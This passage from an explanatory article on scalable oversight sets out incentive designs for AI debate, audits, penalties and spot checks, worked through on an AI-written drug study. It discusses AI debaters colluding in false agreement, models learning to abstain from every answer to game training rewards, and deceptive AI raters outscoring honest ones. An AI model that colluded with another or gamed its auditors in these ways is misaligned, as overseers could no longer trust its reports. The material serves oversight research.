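| 0.2 or less | No rate is enough |

This is an illustrative model, not an experimental finding. It compares a false agreement with an open dispute in which each debater expects half a point. If the debaters could just as easily agree on the truth, they would earn the bonus honestly, and any chance of detection would make the truth more attractive. The danger is greatest when the truth takes work to find. The condition is also stricter than necessary if the judge is good, because a debater may then break the pact anyway. With $q$ at 69%, $a \cdot d \cdot L$ has to exceed only 0.01 to make breaking it worthwhile. But when one model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training could reinforce both sides of a pact at once.

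*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition for one AI that solves problems and another that audits it. The paper starts from Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. Because audits can also condemn honest work, deterrence depends on the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Suppose a false study earns 0.2 more than an honest one and the penalty is 1. If audits catch half of all false studies and never condemn honest ones, the ministry must audit 40% of studies to cancel the gain from a false study. If audits also condemn 20% of honest studies, it must audit 67%.

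### Why audits catch less as the gap grows

The detection rate depends on how capable the auditors are compared with the systems they audit. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why research done by AI may contain errors that human reviewers miss, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. The paper is about AI safety research, but most of its reasons also apply to the heart study.

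Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. An AI may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an AI that tests whether another model is scheming might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model. As AI systems improve, some of their arguments may use concepts that no reviewer can follow. These systems also produce work faster than people can read it.

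A second audit by another AI may not help much, because models that share training data tend to share errors. In the table, lowering $d$ from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the number of audits needed, and lowering it further to 0.2 makes auditing useless at that penalty.

The ministry can keep $d$ high for some kinds of claim. For example, a program can compare every quotation with the patient records. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes this kind of check after finding that dishonest debaters used fake evidence. It makes both $a$ and $d$ almost 1 for misquotation, though a genuine quotation can still mislead. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) tested audits that checked one randomly chosen type of claim in each document. The rate of bad approvals was only 0.004, even when lying was profitable. But a check could show those claims to be inconsistent,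 whereas an AI's most serious errors may escape every available check.

If an audit has no chance of detecting a lie, no finite penalty will deter it. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves this for insurance contracts and lists three possible responses: improving the verification, no longer accepting the kind of report that nobody can verify, or living with the risk.

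### Why a larger penalty may not make up for weak audits

In theory, a ministry could make up for a low $d$ by raising $L$. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a government that audits benefit claims, and they assume that applicants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the government. They prove that larger penalties can only help. In their model, the government commits to its audit rates in advance, and no honest claim fails an audit.

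Mistaken audits limit how large the penalty can be. Suppose honest debaters who agree are wrong 10% of the time, and audits condemn 10% of true answers. If $d$ is 0.25, the ministry needs $a \cdot L$ above 0.8 to deter false agreement. But if $a \cdot L$ exceeds 1.74, honest debaters also lose more from audits than they gain from the bonus, so they stop agreeing. If $d$ falls to 0.12, $a \cdot L$ must be between 1.67 and 1.96. If $d$ is 0.10, audits condemn true and false answers equally often, and no penalty can deter false agreement without also deterring honest agreement.

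A larger penalty can also make auditors audit less often if they choose when to audit. In Agarwal and colleagues' basic model, the equilibrium audit rate is the gain from misconduct divided by the penalty. With a gain of 0.2, raising the penalty from 1 to 2 cuts the audit rate from 20% to 10%. The rate of misconduct stays the same because it depends only on the auditor's rewards. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. In laboratory experiments, higher penalties reduced inspections, but they also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts. The ministry can avoid the problem by setting a fixed audit rate itself.

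*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a further difficulty, which arises in training models that may decline to answer. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one incurs a penalty, and declining earns 0. With a penalty of 4.5, a rational forecaster would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded 4.5/5.5, or 82%. But a model in training can learn to decline everything if answering every question would lose points on average, because learning to decline hard questions also makes it decline easy ones. The average reward rises towards zero as the model declines more often, so the training curve looks like progress. In one experiment, a small model took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve.

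Some training algorithms also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. They compare each attempt with a group of others and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight attempts decline to answer and the eighth is wrong. The training signal for the wrong answer is −2.65 whether the penalty is 4.5 or 1, because a bigger penalty raises the standard deviation in proportion. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, instead of the 82% that a penalty of 4.5 would otherwise require.

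Debaters who lose points for a false agreement but not for a dispute could likewise learn never to agree. Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer and state its confidence, with a proper scoring rule as the reward. The developer then decides which answers to use. Agarwal and colleagues instead adjust the rewards during training. On programming problems, their method cut the share of wrong programs a model submitted from 62% to 29%, while fixed rewards left it at about 60%. They ran each method only once, and on a different set of problems their model declined to answer much more often than the others.

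### When spot checks work better than comparing reviewers

People who review studies may also agree for the wrong reasons. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) consider raters who can either examine something carefully or use an easy cue that everyone can see, such as the grammar of an essay or the decor of a restaurant. They prove that no payment rule based only on the raters' reports can guarantee that careful work is the best-paid equilibrium, unless the designer already knows what pattern of reports to expect from careful raters. Reports based on a cue can match each other at least as well as careful ones, and they take less effort.

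A ministry with a trusted team could have that team check a random share of the studies, then reward reviewers for matching the team's verdicts. For the unchecked studies, it could pay reviewers by peer prediction or give them a flat fee. Gao and colleagues found that peer prediction usually requires more checks than a flat fee, even though it uses more information.

The earlier example of reviewers who are right 80% of the time shows why. Under the payment that subtracts blind agreement, honest reviewers average 0.18 points, while reviewers who all judge by page length average 0.50. Suppose the trusted team is always right and the ministry uses the same kind of payment for checks. An honest reviewer then averages 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30 on a checked study, and one who goes by length averages 0. Let careful reading take effort worth 0.03 points, and let $p$ be the share of studies checked. With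 a flat fee for the rest, honest work pays best if

$$0.30p > 0.03, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 10\%$$

With peer prediction for the rest, honest work by everyone pays more than judging by length only if

$$0.30p + 0.18(1-p) - 0.03 > 0.50(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > 56\%$$

The checks in the second case must overcome the reward for going along with the group. With a flat fee, each reviewer's pay depends only on the trusted team, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

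Gao and colleagues prove that a flat fee needs no more spot checks than peer prediction if the effortless strategy is an equilibrium without checks and would pay more than honest work even if careful reading took no effort. Under some further assumptions, this result covers every scheme they examined that works without advance knowledge of the reports. It also matters for AI raters, because deceptive copies sometimes outscored honest ones in Qiu and colleagues' tests once half the group was deceptive. But spot checks need a trusted evaluator who doesn't rely on the same cue as the raters, and peer prediction may be the only option for questions that nobody can check.

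### A full design for the heart study

Li and colleagues motivate their debate protocol with an AI agent that carries out a social science research project, a case much like the heart study. The following design, which nobody has tried as a whole, combines their approach with registered tests, spot checks and separate payments.

The AI system that wrote the study registers its exact claim, that the drug cuts second heart attacks by a fifth, and the rule connecting its evidence to that claim. The human reviewer lists five re-analyses that could expose a flaw. After an arbiter rules on any objections, the AI system seals a forecast for each re-analysis.

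A second AI of equal ability, with the same records, code and computing power, acts as critic and can concede or dispute the claim. If it concedes, each debater gets half a point. A critic that disputes a sound study before a competent judge can expect less than half a point, so it has a reason to concede without a bonus for agreeing. In a dispute, both debaters keep to a word limit, a program checks their quotations, and they narrow the argument to steps that a person can judge. The reviewer doesn't debate, because the author is far more skilled.

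**Judging.** Five people with different training each read a separate transcript and vote without consulting one another. They record their opinion and confidence before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues stress that a designer needs the earlier opinions to separate what the judges learned during the debate from what they already knew. A tested AI judge handles most training debates, and the human panel judges a random sample of them.

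**Audit.** An independent team rebuilds 10% of all studies from the raw records and runs one re-analysis drawn from the reviewer's list. The ministry makes both draws after the verdict. The audit includes studies that the critic conceded, because no judge has examined those. It also includes rejected studies, because if only false acceptances led to penalties, the two AIs could avoid every penalty by getting all studies rejected.

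The payments are as follows:

| Party | Payment or reward | What it must not depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Its share of the judges' votes, a score for its forecasts, and a penalty if an audit overturns the verdict | Whether the ministry adopts the drug |
| Critic | The rest of the votes, and the same penalty | How often it agrees with the author |
| Judges | A flat fee, plus a reward for matching the audit when there is one | Which side wins, or how the debaters score |
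| Audit team | A flat fee, plus a reward for finding errors that the ministry has planted | Whether the audit supports the verdict |

Payments to judges have to stay separate from the debaters' rewards. A judge who earned more when the author won would have a reason to vote for the author. Tying the debaters' rewards to the judges' payments would be just as harmful, though less obviously. If the ministry paid judges for agreeing with each other and gave the debaters a share of that payment, the debaters would in effect receive an agreement bonus. Their rewards would no longer add up to a constant, and both could gain by producing a transcript that misled every judge in the same way.

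Planted errors keep the audit team alert even when real errors are rare. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. When the ministry estimates how many studies are wrong, it must also account for how it selected the ones it examined. Suppose the critic disputes 40 of 200 studies and the judges reject 24 of them. Audits of 16 of the 160 conceded studies find two more that are wrong. Because the audits covered one in ten conceded studies, each of those two stands for ten, so the estimate is 24 + 20 = 44 wrong studies, or 22%. Dividing the 26 known errors by the 56 studies examined would give 46%.

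The audits take six weeks, so the developer has to apply their results in a later round of training. They also make the rewards noisy. Only one study in ten gets an audit, and each audit runs one of five tests, so the arbiter must multiply the forecast score by 50 to keep the same average incentive. Wrong audits could also do lasting damage. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases each wrong verdict leads to several mistakes in learning, however good the learning method is.

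**Leaving the dispute unresolved.** The ministry treats the claim as unproven if fewer than four of the five judges agree, or if the conclusion depends on a step that nobody can check. It then keeps its guidelines unchanged and waits for the large randomised trial. The debaters still divide the point according to the votes, so neither earns a separate reward for an "unproven" result. Whether it was reasonable to leave out patients over 85 is partly a question of values, so the ministry publishes both arguments and decides for itself.

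### Which mechanism suits which dispute

Few disputes need every part of this design. The table matches common situations to mechanisms, with the failure most likely to undermine each one.

| Situation | Suitable mechanism | Main failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth will come out later | Proper scoring rule for registered forecasts | The author chooses convenient questions | Forecasts are accurate, but about matters that affect no decision |
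| An affordable test bears on the dispute | Random draw from the weaker party's list of tests | The list leaves out the real flaw | No possible result would change anyone's mind much |
| Two equally able AIs disagree and a judge can check the disputed step | Debate with rewards that add up to a constant | Judge hacking | The critic wins almost every debate and stops conceding |
| A long argument can survive a few errors | Random checks of its parts | People share a mistake about the parts | Disputes keep ending on the same kind of question |
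| A human disagrees with a much stronger AI | Registered test, or an equally strong AI as critic | The AI wins although it is wrong | The AI wins more often, but audits find no fewer errors |
| Two AIs agree | Random audits, with no bonus for agreement | Collusion or a shared blind spot | Agreement rises, but audits find no fewer errors |
| People rate many similar items and a trusted team can check some | Flat fee plus spot checks | The team relies on the same cue as the raters | Raters match each other much better than they match the checks |
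| Nobody can check the answer | Peer prediction or the Bayesian truth serum | Raters agree on something irrelevant | Verdicts follow length, speaking order or a company's name |
| The dispute is about values | Published arguments and an accountable decision | People treat a vote as a fact | The verdict changes with the make-up of the panel |

### Measuring how much honesty pays

To compare whole designs, a developer can measure how much more an AI earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a false answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this the agent score difference. The developer runs each question twice, once with the AI arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and calculates

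$$\text{ASD} = \ln p_{\text{true}} - \ln p_{\text{false}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability the judge gives to the answer the AI defended. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to one, because they come from separate runs.

The agent score difference exposes a weakness that the judge's accuracy can hide. A judge who believes everything an AI says will usually be right if the AI usually chooses the right answer, as one model did more than 90% of the time in a simple test. But the difference is zero, because the AI would have earned just as much by lying.

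Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the debaters. They used Brier scores instead of logarithms, which gives a scale from −2 to 2:

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge decides alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

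For a debate where both sides speak at once, 1.42 means that the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 86%, compared with 81% when deciding alone. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, apparently because questioning gave the consultant more chances to mislead the judge. The experiment was small, and the models lied because the researchers told them to. A model that learned to deceive during training might be better at it.

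For the heart study, the ministry could apply the same comparison to the full reward, including bonuses and penalties, on older studies with known answers. It should test a colluding critic as well as an honest one. With a bonus of 0.2 and no audits, debaters who agree average 0.7 points each whether their story is true or false. Auditing half of the agreed answers, with $d = 0.25$ and $L = 1$, makes agreeing on the truth worth 0.125 points more than agreeing on a lie. A false agreement still earns more than an open dispute, so the ministry needs to compare the rewards for true agreement, false agreement and open dispute.

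An average difference, like a judge's overall accuracy, can hide the questions on which lying earns more than honesty. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at the worst cases, since a single harmful answer that gets through could matter more than many good ones.
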